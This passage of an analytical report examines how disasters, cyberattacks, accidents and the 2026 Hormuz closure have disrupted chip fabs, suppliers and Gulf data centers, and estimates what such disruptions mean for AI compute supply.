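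Replacing Spruce Pine after a much longer closure would be difficult. In April 2025, China announced more than 35 million tons of high-purity quartz reserves, but Goodin (2026) reports that the quartz was only 99.995% to 99.998% pure in early tests. Spruce Pine quartz is more than 99.999% pure, so the Chinese quartz had at least two to five times as many impurities.

Wafer makers could also use cultured quartz, which companies grow in factories. At Goodin's 2025 price of $200 a kilogram, the material for a 50-kilogram crucible would cost $10,000, compared with no more than $600 for mined quartz. Chipmakers could probably afford the difference, but there might not be enough cultured quartz. The United States imported about 70 tons of it in 2025, while US mines sold or used around 100,000 tons of high-purity quartz. However, much of the mined quartz goes into solar panels and other products,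 and wafer makers could try to outbid those buyers for whatever remained.

### Power cuts in Austin and Arizona

In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the electricity grid in Texas, and the state government ordered chipmakers in Austin to halt operations, according to The Korea Times (2021). The storm also hit fabs owned by NXP and Infineon, which make chips for cars and industry. Samsung knew in advance that its Austin plant would lose power and water, and its executive Han Seung-hoon said this gave the company time to prepare, SamMobile reported. The plant still didn't pass 90% of normal production until March 31, about six weeks after the storm.

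Samsung said the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and caused 300 billion to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million) in damage. That is roughly $3,800 to $5,100 per wafer. The same number of AI accelerator wafers would have been worth considerably more.

A chip factory can take weeks to recover from a power cut of a few days. Staff must clean the air, bring the temperature and humidity back within narrow limits, and recalibrate the machines. Ultrapure water picks up impurities when it stands in the pipes, so they may have to flush the whole system. They must also pump down the vacuum chambers again, and films that have built up inside furnaces can flake off as the furnaces cool.

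If the fab has to scrap a batch, customers wait even longer, because a replacement takes 45 to 60 days to make, according to Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Samsung Lost More than $268 Million During Power Shutdown in Texas*. With advance notice, staff can bring wafers to a safe stopping point before the machines shut down.

The Austin shutdown had little to do with AI. An analyst quoted by Daily Maverick (2021) said the lost output would affect car parts and mid-range smartphones. Texas's data centers came through the storm well, according to the trade magazine DCD. Data centers have backup generators, and engineers can resume an interrupted AI training run from its last saved copy. An interruption does more lasting harm in a chip factory because the damage to half-made wafers can't be undone.

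In September 2025, a power failure in Arizona interrupted the supply of industrial gases to a TSMC fab whose customers include Nvidia and AMD. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that the failure stopped a gas plant run by Linde, and that the fab shut down for at least a few hours and scrapped thousands of wafers. TSMC confirmed the supplier's outage but not the losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*. The fab had its own generators and never lost power, but it couldn't run without the gases.

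TSMC's profit in Arizona fell by 99% that quarter, from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million. Digitimes blamed the outage, while Taiwan News pointed to the rising costs of the second fab there. The outage probably accounts for only part of the fall, which was about $130 million. If TSMC scrapped 5,000 wafers, each would have had to be worth around $26,000 to explain all of it, at least five times the value of the Austin wafers.

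Some electrical faults do no harm. The voltage at Fab 18A in Tainan, which makes some of TSMC's most advanced chips, once dropped by as much as 90%, but customers were unaffected, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC's cutting-edge fab is hit by 90% voltage drop*.

### Taiwan's water

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water after many production steps to remove chemicals and particles. A large fab uses tens of thousands of tons a day, even though it recycles much of its water. Drought usually gives more warning than a power cut, because reservoirs take months to empty. The government can use that time to bring in water from elsewhere and reduce other users' consumption.

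In 2021, Taiwan had the worst drought in its history and imposed widespread water controls, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan*. Technology companies competed for water and for the tanker trucks to carry it, 聯合新聞網 reported in 2026. Most chipmakers have since signed long-term contracts with large trucking firms. Trucks can cover only a small shortfall. A fab that used 20,000 tons of water a day would need 70 daily truckloads of 20 tons each to make up for a 7% cut, and 1,000 to replace its entire supply.

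The winter of 2025–26 was even drier in parts of the island. Western Taiwan had only 24.3 millimeters of rain from December to February, the least in 75 years, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. In Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters and several fabs, the two main reservoirs received 23% less water than in the same period of the 2021 drought, usually called the "hundred-year drought" in Taiwan (鍾, 廖 and 楊, 2026, *水情吃緊》6月底前 拚民生不用分區供水*).

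This time, the restrictions on chipmakers were mild. From March 12, the authorities reduced water pressure in Hsinchu at night, which in principle left household and industrial supply unaffected. Science parks there voluntarily cut their water use by 7% (Tseng and Lee, 2026, *WRA raises Taichung water alert to green; Hsinchu remains at yellow*). TSMC said it expected no material effect on its operations.

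Hsinchu managed with so little rain because the government brought in water from other places and other users:

- Reservoirs in neighboring Taoyuan and Miaoli sent 232,000 tons a day.
- The Touqian River, which farmers also use for irrigation, provided 270,000 tons a day for the public supply, up from 120,000.
- Emergency wells could add 31,000 tons a day, according to 聯合新聞網.

Together these gave Hsinchu about 413,000 tons of water a day more than it would otherwise have had. Taipei helped indirectly. According to the Liberty Times, the city increased its deliveries to neighboring areas from 195,000 to nearly 900,000 tons a day so that Taoyuan's reservoir could keep more water for Hsinchu and its science park.

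Farmers bore more of the burden than fabs did. In Hsinchu and Miaoli, they received irrigation water for three days and then none for the next three, which officials expected to save up to 30% (Yang and Chung, 2026, *Ministry announces drought-response measures*). The government was prepared to limit farming to keep the fabs running, and would probably do so again.

The drought still worried TSMC, whose chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that he had wondered a month earlier whether to start using water trucks. Heavy rain then added about 690 million tons to Taiwan's supply and ended the emergency, according to 蕃新聞's *水也是AI時代的戰略資產 台經社籲水安全投資* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026) reported that on June 11, after a week of that rain, reservoirs held about one month of safe storage. In March, the government had aimed only to avoid rationing household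 water by district until the end of June. Nobody knows how much the fabs would have had to cut back if the summer rains had failed.

To protect against drought, Taiwan had finished 11 pipelines that move water between regions by October 2026, according to NOWnews, and it hopes to complete another five within two to three years. Pipelines are most useful when one region is short of water and another has some to spare, so they help less when the whole island is dry.

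Reclaimed water is more dependable in a general drought, because cities keep producing wastewater. Science parks were using 76,100 tons of it a day by February 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. The government has approved 16 reclamation plants with a planned output of 606,900 tons a day, nearly eight times as much, though not all of it will go to science parks. The government has also restored the full rate of a levy on about 1,300 heavy water users. Officials told Taiwan's Central News Agency that they expect this to save 60 million tons a year, or about 164,000 tons a day.

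### Floods and typhoons in 2026

In August 2026, two months after the drought ended, parts of Kaohsiung and Pingtung in southern Taiwan received nearly 2,000 millimeters of rain in three days, about 70% of Taiwan's annual average. Kaohsiung and Tainan closed offices and schools, but TSMC, which has fabs in both cities, said all its Taiwanese factories were operating normally, according to Khaleej Times' *Offices, schools closed in southern Taiwan due to torrential rain* (2026).

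Typhoon Champi, one of the Pacific's strongest storms of the year, closed almost all of Taiwan on October 23, but TSMC again reported normal operations (The Business Times, *Taiwan shuts down ahead of Typhoon Champi, nearly 1,000 flights cancelled*, 2026). More than 167,000 homes lost power at one point, though the electricity company soon reconnected most of them (The Straits Times, *Typhoon Champi sweeps past Taiwan, one dead and 500 injured*, 2026). The storm had weakened by the time it reached Taiwan and only brushed the northeast coast, while most of TSMC's fabs are in the west. A typhoon that brought down the main transmission lines to Hsinchu or Tainan, or a shortage of the imported natural gas that Taiwan's power stations burn, would be a much harder test.

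## Cyberattacks and accidents at chip makers and their suppliers

A fab can also lose production while its power, water and buildings are intact. Between 2018 and 2021, a computer virus, a bad batch of chemicals and a fire in a single machine each reduced a large chipmaker's output. In 2023, a ransomware attack on a parts supplier delayed deliveries of chipmaking machines. The companies published enough figures to compare the damage.

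### The virus at TSMC, August 2018

On the evening of August 3, 2018, a virus began spreading among TSMC's machines in Taiwan. It was the first time a virus had brought down a TSMC facility, according to Fortune (2018). In a statement two days later, TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake made while installing software for a new tool. Ted Chen of the Taipei Times wrote that staff had connected the tool to the company's network without first checking it for viruses, and that the infection then spread to other plants.

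The virus was a variant of WannaCry, ransomware that had disrupted companies around the world in 2017. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, but TSMC received no ransom demand and the virus encrypted none of its data. Chief executive C.C. Wei denied that it was a targeted attack or sabotage. WannaCry was designed to do harm, but it seems to have reached TSMC by accident.

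TSMC had about 80% of the affected tools working again by the afternoon of August 5, and the rest by August 6. The 7 nm fabs, its most advanced at the time, took the longest to recover. The whole recovery took about as long as the one after the April 2024 earthquake.

TSMC first expected the virus to reduce the quarter's revenue by 3%, then lowered the estimate to 2%, or about $170 million. TSMC (2018) reported in its quarterly results that it had made up about 75% of the affected shipments before the end of September. If the 2% estimate didn't account for this recovery, only about $40 million of sales slipped into the next quarter. Total revenue for the quarter was $8.49 billion, within the range TSMC had forecast before the virus. TSMC's 2018 annual report puts the loss at NT$2.6 billion ($85 million), slightly less than the 2024 earthquake cost the company.

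The distance between TSMC's sites, one of its main protections against earthquakes, did not stop the virus, because a virus can spread between plants on a shared network however far apart they are. TSMC has since added an automated system to stop staff from installing unprotected tools, and stronger controls to keep a virus from spreading between fabs.

### Ransomware at MKS Instruments, February 2023

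MKS Instruments, an American company that makes lasers, vacuum equipment and other parts for chipmaking machines, discovered a ransomware attack on February 3, 2023. According to *MKS Reschedules Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2022 Earnings Call* (2023), the attack affected the company's ability to process orders, ship products and serve customers in its vacuum and photonics divisions, but did not affect its materials division.

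Before the attack, MKS Instruments (2023) had expected revenue of about $1 billion for the quarter. At the end of February it estimated that the attack would reduce this by at least $200 million. Actual revenue was $794 million, according to MKS Instruments' *Form 8-K* (2023), and sales to the semiconductor industry fell to $309 million from $503 million in the previous quarter. Weakening demand also contributed to the shortfall. On its earnings call in May, MKS Instruments (2023) attributed about $160 million to the attack, or 16% of the revenue it had expected.

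The attack soon affected Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines. Its *Form 8-K* (2023), filed on February 16, forecast sales of about $6.4 billion for the quarter ending in April, after a $250 million reduction because of a "cybersecurity event" at a supplier. Applied did not name the supplier, but Bloomberg's *Applied Materials’ Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* connected the reduction to the attack on MKS.

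Applied expected to lose more in sales than MKS lost from all its customers together, probably because a machine worth millions of dollars can't ship without every essential part, even a cheap one. The two losses shouldn't be added together, though, because the price of Applied's machines includes the parts it buys from MKS.

Applied's large inventory did not prevent the shortfall. At the end of January, the company held $6.05 billion of inventory, or about five months of stock based on the quarter's $3.59 billion cost of products sold, but evidently not enough of the parts it needed from MKS. The wafer makers were better placed after Hurricane Helene because their stocks included the material that Spruce Pine had stopped supplying.

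Most of the missing sales were probably just delayed. MKS had restored its operations worldwide by May 3 and expected to recover most of its missing revenue by the end of June. Applied's $250 million figure was an early estimate, equal to three or four days of its sales.

A delay of that length would hardly have affected chip supply. Late machines could hold up new production lines but not existing fabs, as after the Kumamoto earthquake, and chipmakers were cutting equipment spending in early 2023 anyway. Even in 2026, when machines were scarce, a similar attack would have to delay much more than a few days' worth of sales to cause a noticeable shortage of AI accelerators.

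### Contaminated photoresist at TSMC, January 2019

Five months after the virus, TSMC lost more production to a faulty chemical. On January 19, 2019, it discovered that a batch of photoresist had contaminated wafers at Fab 14B in Tainan. The supplier had treated one component incorrectly, which created an unwanted polymer in the photoresist, according to TSMC (2019). Engineers noticed the problem only when too few chips on the wafers worked.

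The late discovery made the loss larger. A machine breakdown is obvious at once, but a slightly impure chemical can spoil wafers for days or weeks while every machine appears to be running normally. TSMC eventually scrapped more wafers than it had first planned, and it expected the incident to reduce its first-quarter revenue by $550 million, or about 7%.

TSMC did not publish the number of wafers. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions unconfirmed press reports of 10,000 to 30,000, but those numbers look too low. Even 30,000 wafers would account for $550 million only if they sold for more than $18,000 each, and the affected 12 nm and 16 nm processes were not TSMC's most expensive. The Digitimes analyst who estimated the losses at Kumamoto in 2026 assumed $3,000 a wafer for a similar range of processes. At twice that price, $550 million would be about 92,000 wafers.

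TSMC planned to replace all the scrapped wafers in the second quarter, so most of the $550 million was only delayed. It did lose the cost of the ruined wafers, which it recorded as NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million). It also brought some other production forward, and TSMC (2019) later put the net reduction in first-quarter revenue at about 3.5%. Second-quarter revenue rose to $7.75 billion, slightly above the company's forecast, according to TSMC (2019).

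TSMC had room to make replacement wafers because demand for chips was weak in early 2019 and many customers were still using up their stocks. If it had to scrap a similar share of wafers on its fully booked 3 nm and 5 nm lines in 2026, each replacement would displace a wafer for another order, and the shortage could outlast the time needed to make new wafers.

### The fire at Renesas, March 2021

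On March 19, 2021, an excessive electric current ignited equipment used to plate wafers with copper at Renesas's Naka plant in northeastern Japan. Firefighters put the fire out in less than six hours. The fire burned about 600 square meters, or 5% of the cleanroom on the affected floor, according to Renesas's *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021). Eleven machines burned, about 2% of those in the building.

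All production on the plant's 300 mm wafer line stopped. The fire had damaged the air conditioning and pure water supply, and smoke had spread through the cleanroom. Workers had to reinforce beams, clear away soot and replace filters before they could restart the undamaged machines. An inspection found another 12 damaged machines. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) reports that about three-quarters of the wafers in process were unharmed.

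Production resumed on April 17, after 29 days, at just under 10% of normal capacity. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) set targets of 30% within about a week, 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May. The line had reached 88% by the end of May, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) announced a full recovery on June 24, 97 days after the fire. Renesas expected shipments to return to normal in the third week of July, because the new wafers still had to pass through the line.

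These dates allow a rough estimate of the lost output. Suppose that Renesas met its April targets and that capacity rose steadily between the known points:

- March 19 to April 17: 29 days of normal output lost
- April 17 to April 30: about 9 days
- May: about 10 days
- June 1 to June 24: about 1 day

In total, the line lost about 49 days of production, or 13% of its annual output, after a fire that burned one machine in fifty.

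Other factories made up part of the loss. Renesas could technically move about two-thirds of the line's products to its other plants or to contract chipmakers, but at first those factories were too busy to take all the work. By mid-April, Renesas expected to replace 98% of two months' output for the products it could outsource. No other factory could make the remaining third of the line's products.

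The fire came during a worldwide chip shortage, a month after the Texas storm. Renesas made about 30% of the microcontrollers used in cars, according to Taipei Times (2021), and two-thirds of the affected line's output went to the car industry. Renesas' *UPDATE 8* (2021) put the company's loss for the first half of the year at 23.9 billion yen (about $219 million), including repairs and ruined stock. That equaled 13% of the operating profit that Renesas (2022) reported for all of 2021.

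Damaged machines at an advanced fab could take longer to replace than those at Renesas. By the end of April, Renesas had secured replacements for 17 of its 23 damaged machines and managed without replacing four others, partly because some of the new machines had more capacity. A fab that lost several EUV scanners would depend on ASML for every replacement.

### Have attacks done more damage than accidents?

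In these four cases, the accidents did more damage than the cyberattacks. The table lists lost or delayed sales separately from reported losses and direct costs, because a company can recover delayed sales later.

| Event | Production affected | Time to recover | Sales lost or delayed | Reported loss or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC virus, August 2018 | Tools at several fabs | 3 days | About $170 million | $85 million |
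| TSMC photoresist, January 2019 | Wafers at one fab | Replacement wafers due by the end of June | $550 million | About $110 million |
| Renesas fire, March 2021 | One production line | 97 days | $160 million to $220 million (estimate) | About $219 million |
| MKS ransomware, February 2023 | Two divisions of a parts supplier | Within three months | $160 million at MKS, $250 million at Applied | $7 million in direct costs at MKS |

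The fire caused the longest interruption and the largest reported loss, while the faulty photoresist delayed the most sales. Only the attack on MKS was clearly deliberate. The losses at MKS and Applied add up to $410 million, even with some sales counted twice, and this is less than the value of the sales the photoresist delayed.

This is weak evidence about how much harm a determined attacker could do. Ransomware groups want a payment, and wrecking the victim's factory wouldn't help them get it. A government trying to hold back a rival's AI program would have different aims. The comparison also covers only events with detailed published figures, and companies have more reason to keep quiet about an attack than about a fire that everyone can see.

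### AI-assisted hacking

All four events happened before AI systems could do much hacking on their own. AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws could make attacks cheaper and more frequent, since attackers would need fewer skilled people. Chipmakers can use the same systems to find and fix flaws first. But the MKS case suggests that protecting the largest companies isn't enough, because they depend on suppliers that may be less well protected.

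More frequent attacks would not necessarily reduce chip output much. The 2018 virus affected about 2% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter, or 0.5% for the year. Ten similar incidents in one year would interrupt about 5% of annual production, and TSMC could make up some of that if it had spare capacity. This would be a modest setback for AI developers, whose total compute has been more than tripling each year.

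Attacks on many companies at once would be harder to recover from than an attack on one. TSMC and MKS each recovered while the rest of the industry was working normally. If several chipmakers and equipment suppliers were down together, they would compete for the same specialists, as the plants in Kumamoto did after the 2026 earthquake. A fab might also be unable to get parts from a supplier that was still recovering. AI could make simultaneous attacks easier by doing work that would otherwise require a separate team of hackers for each target.

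The length of a stoppage would also depend on what the attack damaged. TSMC took three days to clean its infected tools, but Renesas took more than three months to recover from its fire, mostly because it had to clean the building and obtain and start up replacement machines. An attack that disabled software would probably cause a stoppage closer in length to TSMC's, unless it also ruined wafers that were being processed.

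## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the strikes on Gulf data centers

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before 2026, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium passed through it. Taiwan and South Korea rely on imported gas for much of their electricity, and chip factories need helium to cool wafers. When Iran closed the strait at the end of February 2026, chipmakers faced shortages of both gas and helium. Iranian drones also hit commercial data centers in the Gulf, so the war threatened existing computing capacity as well as chip production.

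### Nine months of attacks on shipping

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on February 28. Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned ships to stay out of the Strait of Hormuz, attacked some that entered and laid mines. Soon hardly any tankers passed through. Iran also fired missiles and drones at neighboring countries that host American forces. In March it hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest natural gas plant and the source of Qatar's helium.

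The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 8, which was supposed to reopen the strait. Talks then failed, and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports on April 13. The two presidents signed a second agreement on June 17, but fighting resumed on July 8 after Iran struck several commercial ships.

Traffic through the strait was still far below normal in late November. According to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), about 138 vessels a day used the strait in 2025, while the US Navy counted about 32 assisted crossings a day between November 22 and 25. The Navy's figure leaves out ships that crossed without American help, and some of those switch off their tracking signals, so nobody has a complete count. In December, VietnamPlus' *Xung đột tại Trung Đông* (2026) reported on a tally by the Turkish news agency Anadolu that lists at least 150 merchant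 ships attacked since the war began, with October the worst month.

### Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain

Fortune (2026) reported that in the first days of the war, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known time military action disrupted a major US technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Fire added to the damage. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers, fire suppression systems flooded equipment, and cooling failed.

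AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centers. A customer who uses several zones can normally keep working if one of them fails. This protection failed because the attacks damaged more than one zone in the same country. All three zones in the UAE had problems. In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and a second in April, and then the whole region went offline.

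Many customers restored their services long before the data centers were repaired. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were soon running again, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news site that had to move its own website to another AWS region. The banking app of ADCB was still down at that point.

Repairs took far longer. On April 30, AWS listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones (Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). The disruption had by then lasted six and a half months, and AWS gave no date for its end. Some customers permanently lost data (Markovic's *Iranian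 strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

These sites ran ordinary cloud services, not AI clusters, so their loss hardly affected AI compute. A similar attack on an AI data center could be harder to work around. Careem could move to other regions because AWS had ordinary servers free there, but a developer that lost tens of thousands of accelerators might not find that many idle anywhere. It could not restart a training run from a saved copy until it had replacement machines.

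### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published two days after the April ceasefire, considers what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It rates each part of the supply chain by its importance and the risk to it.

| Part of the supply chain | Possible cause of disruption | Risk | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
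| Data centers in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas income, caution | High | Medium to high |

The author expected the war to make little difference to AI overall, mainly because the fabs, the most important part, faced a low risk. The author, whose background is in the economics of AI and compute, disclaimed expertise in war, diplomacy, oil and gas, and especially helium. The forecast also assumed that the war would not escalate dramatically.

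### Gas and electricity for the fabs

By April, the closure had disrupted about 20% of the world's LNG supply and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. Prices in the United States stayed about the same because its export terminals were already working at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not get more US gas.

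Epoch AI nevertheless thought that expensive gas was unlikely to stop a fab, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a chip. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, the bill comes to:

25 billion kWh × NT$3.81 ≈ NT$95 billion, or about $3 billion

That was about 3% of TSMC's revenue, while its operating profit is more than 50% of revenue. If the price of electricity rises to k times its old level and nothing else changes, the extra cost is:

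3% of revenue × (k − 1)

A 70% rise in electricity prices would therefore cost TSMC about 2% of its revenue. A 70% rise in gas prices should do less harm, since power companies also use other fuels and electricity prices usually rise by a smaller percentage than gas prices. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could almost quadruple gas prices in Europe. If Taiwan's electricity became four times as expensive, TSMC would lose about 9% of its revenue. If it became ten times as expensive, TSMC would lose 27%, a little over half of its operating profit. The price would have to reach almost 18 times its old level to wipe out the profit.

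TSMC could also pass on the cost. Epoch AI gives the example of a GPU that Nvidia sells for $40,000 after paying its suppliers $10,000. Even if all $10,000 went to TSMC, electricity would account for only about $300, so doubling the power price would add less than 1% to the price of the GPU.

The calculation shows that chipmakers can afford expensive electricity, but they may not be able to get it in a severe shortage. Officials would then decide who gets power, and they might protect homes and hospitals first. A blackout at a fab could ruin many of its wafers.

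Epoch AI expected that, under rationing, Taiwan and South Korea would cut off other businesses before the fabs. Taiwan's handling of the 2026 drought supports this, since farmers gave up much more of their water than chipmakers did. But TSMC uses so much of the island's electricity that the government might struggle to shield the company completely in a very severe shortage.

The closure of Hormuz did not create a shortage that deep. Most of the world's LNG comes from elsewhere, and Taiwan's government said that a major producing country had promised to meet its needs. Rich buyers could still get gas by paying more. Paying more would not help in a blockade of Taiwan, because tankers could not reach the island.

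TSMC's results fit the forecast so far. For the third quarter of 2026, the company expected revenue of $45.2 billion, nearly 50% above its quarterly average in 2025. Higher chip prices may explain some of that growth, but TSMC could hardly have expected it if its main fabs lacked power. The revenue figure doesn't show how much more TSMC paid for electricity.

Data centers in Europe and Asia have less room for higher costs, though those already built would probably keep running. Epoch AI cites an estimate that electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at US prices, while the chip can earn more than $15,000 in rent. A 70% increase in electricity prices would add $700 a year. But a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could lead an owner to cancel a planned data center, especially if the owner is a small cloud company with weak finances. The chips might then go to the United States, if enough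 sites there had grid connections.

### Helium

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40% to 50% of the machines need it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. The war affected the helium supply more than the natural gas supply because about a third of the world's helium production was trapped in the Gulf.

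Epoch AI and experts interviewed by The New York Times expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers for helium. This is plausible because chipmaking uses 20% to 24% of the world's helium, depending on the estimate, and about 67% of the supply was still available, roughly three times what chipmakers need. If chipmakers used as much as before and nobody increased production, all other users together would have to cut their consumption by a little over 40%.

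Some of those users did face cuts of about that size. A supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory 50% of the helium it had used the year before, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. The laboratory found a second supplier, which later warned that it too was about to run out.

But helium suppliers ration existing customers, often according to past purchases, rather than simply selling to the highest bidder. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that a supplier had restricted the allocation of Polar, a chipmaker. Polar is much smaller than TSMC and doesn't make leading-edge chips, so its experience doesn't contradict Epoch AI's forecast about AI chips, but it does show that chipmakers aren't guaranteed a full supply.

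Taiwan looked especially exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Helium is also difficult to stockpile. It stays liquid in a transport container for at most about 45 days, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, and a long sea voyage uses up much of that time. Wafer makers had months of stored quartz to use after Hurricane Helene, but a fab cannot keep a similar reserve of liquid helium in shipping containers.

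South Korea said in the spring that it had enough helium to last through June. The strait was still mostly closed at the end of June, so its chipmakers must have found other supplies, stretched their reserves or reduced their use. Much of the replacement helium came from the United States, a shift that *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) described in July. By October, spot prices had tripled and, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, US helium exports had risen 70% since the start of the war.

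Helium ran short, but there is no sign that the shortage stopped a leading-edge fab. A chemist told Marketplace in November that he had heard of no plant shutdowns. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person, and a fab could lose some output without shutting down. TSMC's revenue forecast makes a large loss of output unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

Asian chipmakers that switched to American helium still rely on a concentrated source, because most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. An accident there during the war would leave far less helium for chipmakers to buy. In October, the US Department of Energy put helium back on its list of critical materials, which could help new producers get funding.

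The consultant Phil Kornbluth told Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the helium shortage would probably end if the strait reopened. Qatar, however, expects repairs at Ras Laffan to take at least three years. Both could be right, because a partly repaired plant might produce enough helium to end the shortage once shipments could leave the Gulf. But the plant's owner has not disclosed how badly the strikes damaged the helium equipment.

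### Stargate UAE and the Gulf's building plans

Epoch AI expected the attacks to discourage new data centers in the Gulf. The most important project at risk was Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. It is designed to use 1 gigawatt (GW) of power and is the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses now.

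In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

Construction continued anyway. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work on the site "never stopped," according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), published in late October, reported that the developer still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that there had been no broad work stoppages on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the region.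 The closed strait and worldwide demand for data center equipment had both delayed some deliveries.

The war has changed plans for the rest of the campus. Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably spread the remaining 4 GW across the country instead of building it all on one site. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. A network of smaller sites would be harder to destroy but could be less useful for training the largest AI systems, because training works best when the chips are close together. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

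Protecting Gulf data centers also makes them less profitable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI data centers there even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that such facilities are large, easy to find and hard to defend against drones. The consultant Tahir Gok had heard from several international developers that their boards were more reluctant to approve further investment. Microsoft, by contrast, announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030.

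So far, the war has led to redesigns and hesitation but no known cancellation of a major AI project. The evidence comes largely from companies with a reason to sound confident, and developers can decide against a new data center without announcing it. Iran renewed its threats in October, when the speaker of its parliament warned Gulf governments and companies not to provide money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of helping its enemies.

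Even a much worse outcome in the Gulf might not set AI back far. An Epoch AI author doubted that the region would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. If the world lost a tenth of its AI compute but chip production continued, 3.3-fold annual growth would make up the loss in about a month. But a company that had planned its next system around Stargate UAE could face a much longer delay.

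### Gulf money

Epoch AI thought the most important direct effect of the war might be on investment. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion and invest heavily in technology startups. Much of their money comes from oil and gas. In April, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were exporting more than 5 million barrels of oil a day through pipelines that bypass the strait, compared with the 20 million a day that used to pass through it. A long closure could have left the funds with much less to invest.

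Oil exports later recovered much better than the number of ships in the strait suggests. In mid-October, the data company Kpler estimated that the Middle East was exporting more than 24 million barrels a day by all routes, slightly more than before the war. Iran disputes that much of this oil is passing through Hormuz, but the funds' income depends more on the total than on the route. Gas exports have not recovered as well, especially Qatar's, because of the damage at Ras Laffan.

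It is less clear whether the funds have cut their investment in AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies. On November 2, the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). That agreement is about using AI in the oil business, so it doesn't show that Gulf funds are still investing as much as before.

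Epoch AI estimates that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while the world's total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion. Losing all the Gulf money would therefore remove only a few percent of the total. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for most of their data centers from their own profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors, so a fall in Gulf investment would affect them sooner.

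## Spare capacity and chip plants outside Taiwan

Makers of AI chips were already struggling to meet demand when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. A fab needs idle machines to make up the wafers it loses in a stoppage, so one that already runs at full load cannot catch up.

Suppose a fab normally uses a share u of its capacity and stops for T days while orders keep arriving. Once it is running again, it clears the backlog in:

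catch-up time = T × u / (1 − u)

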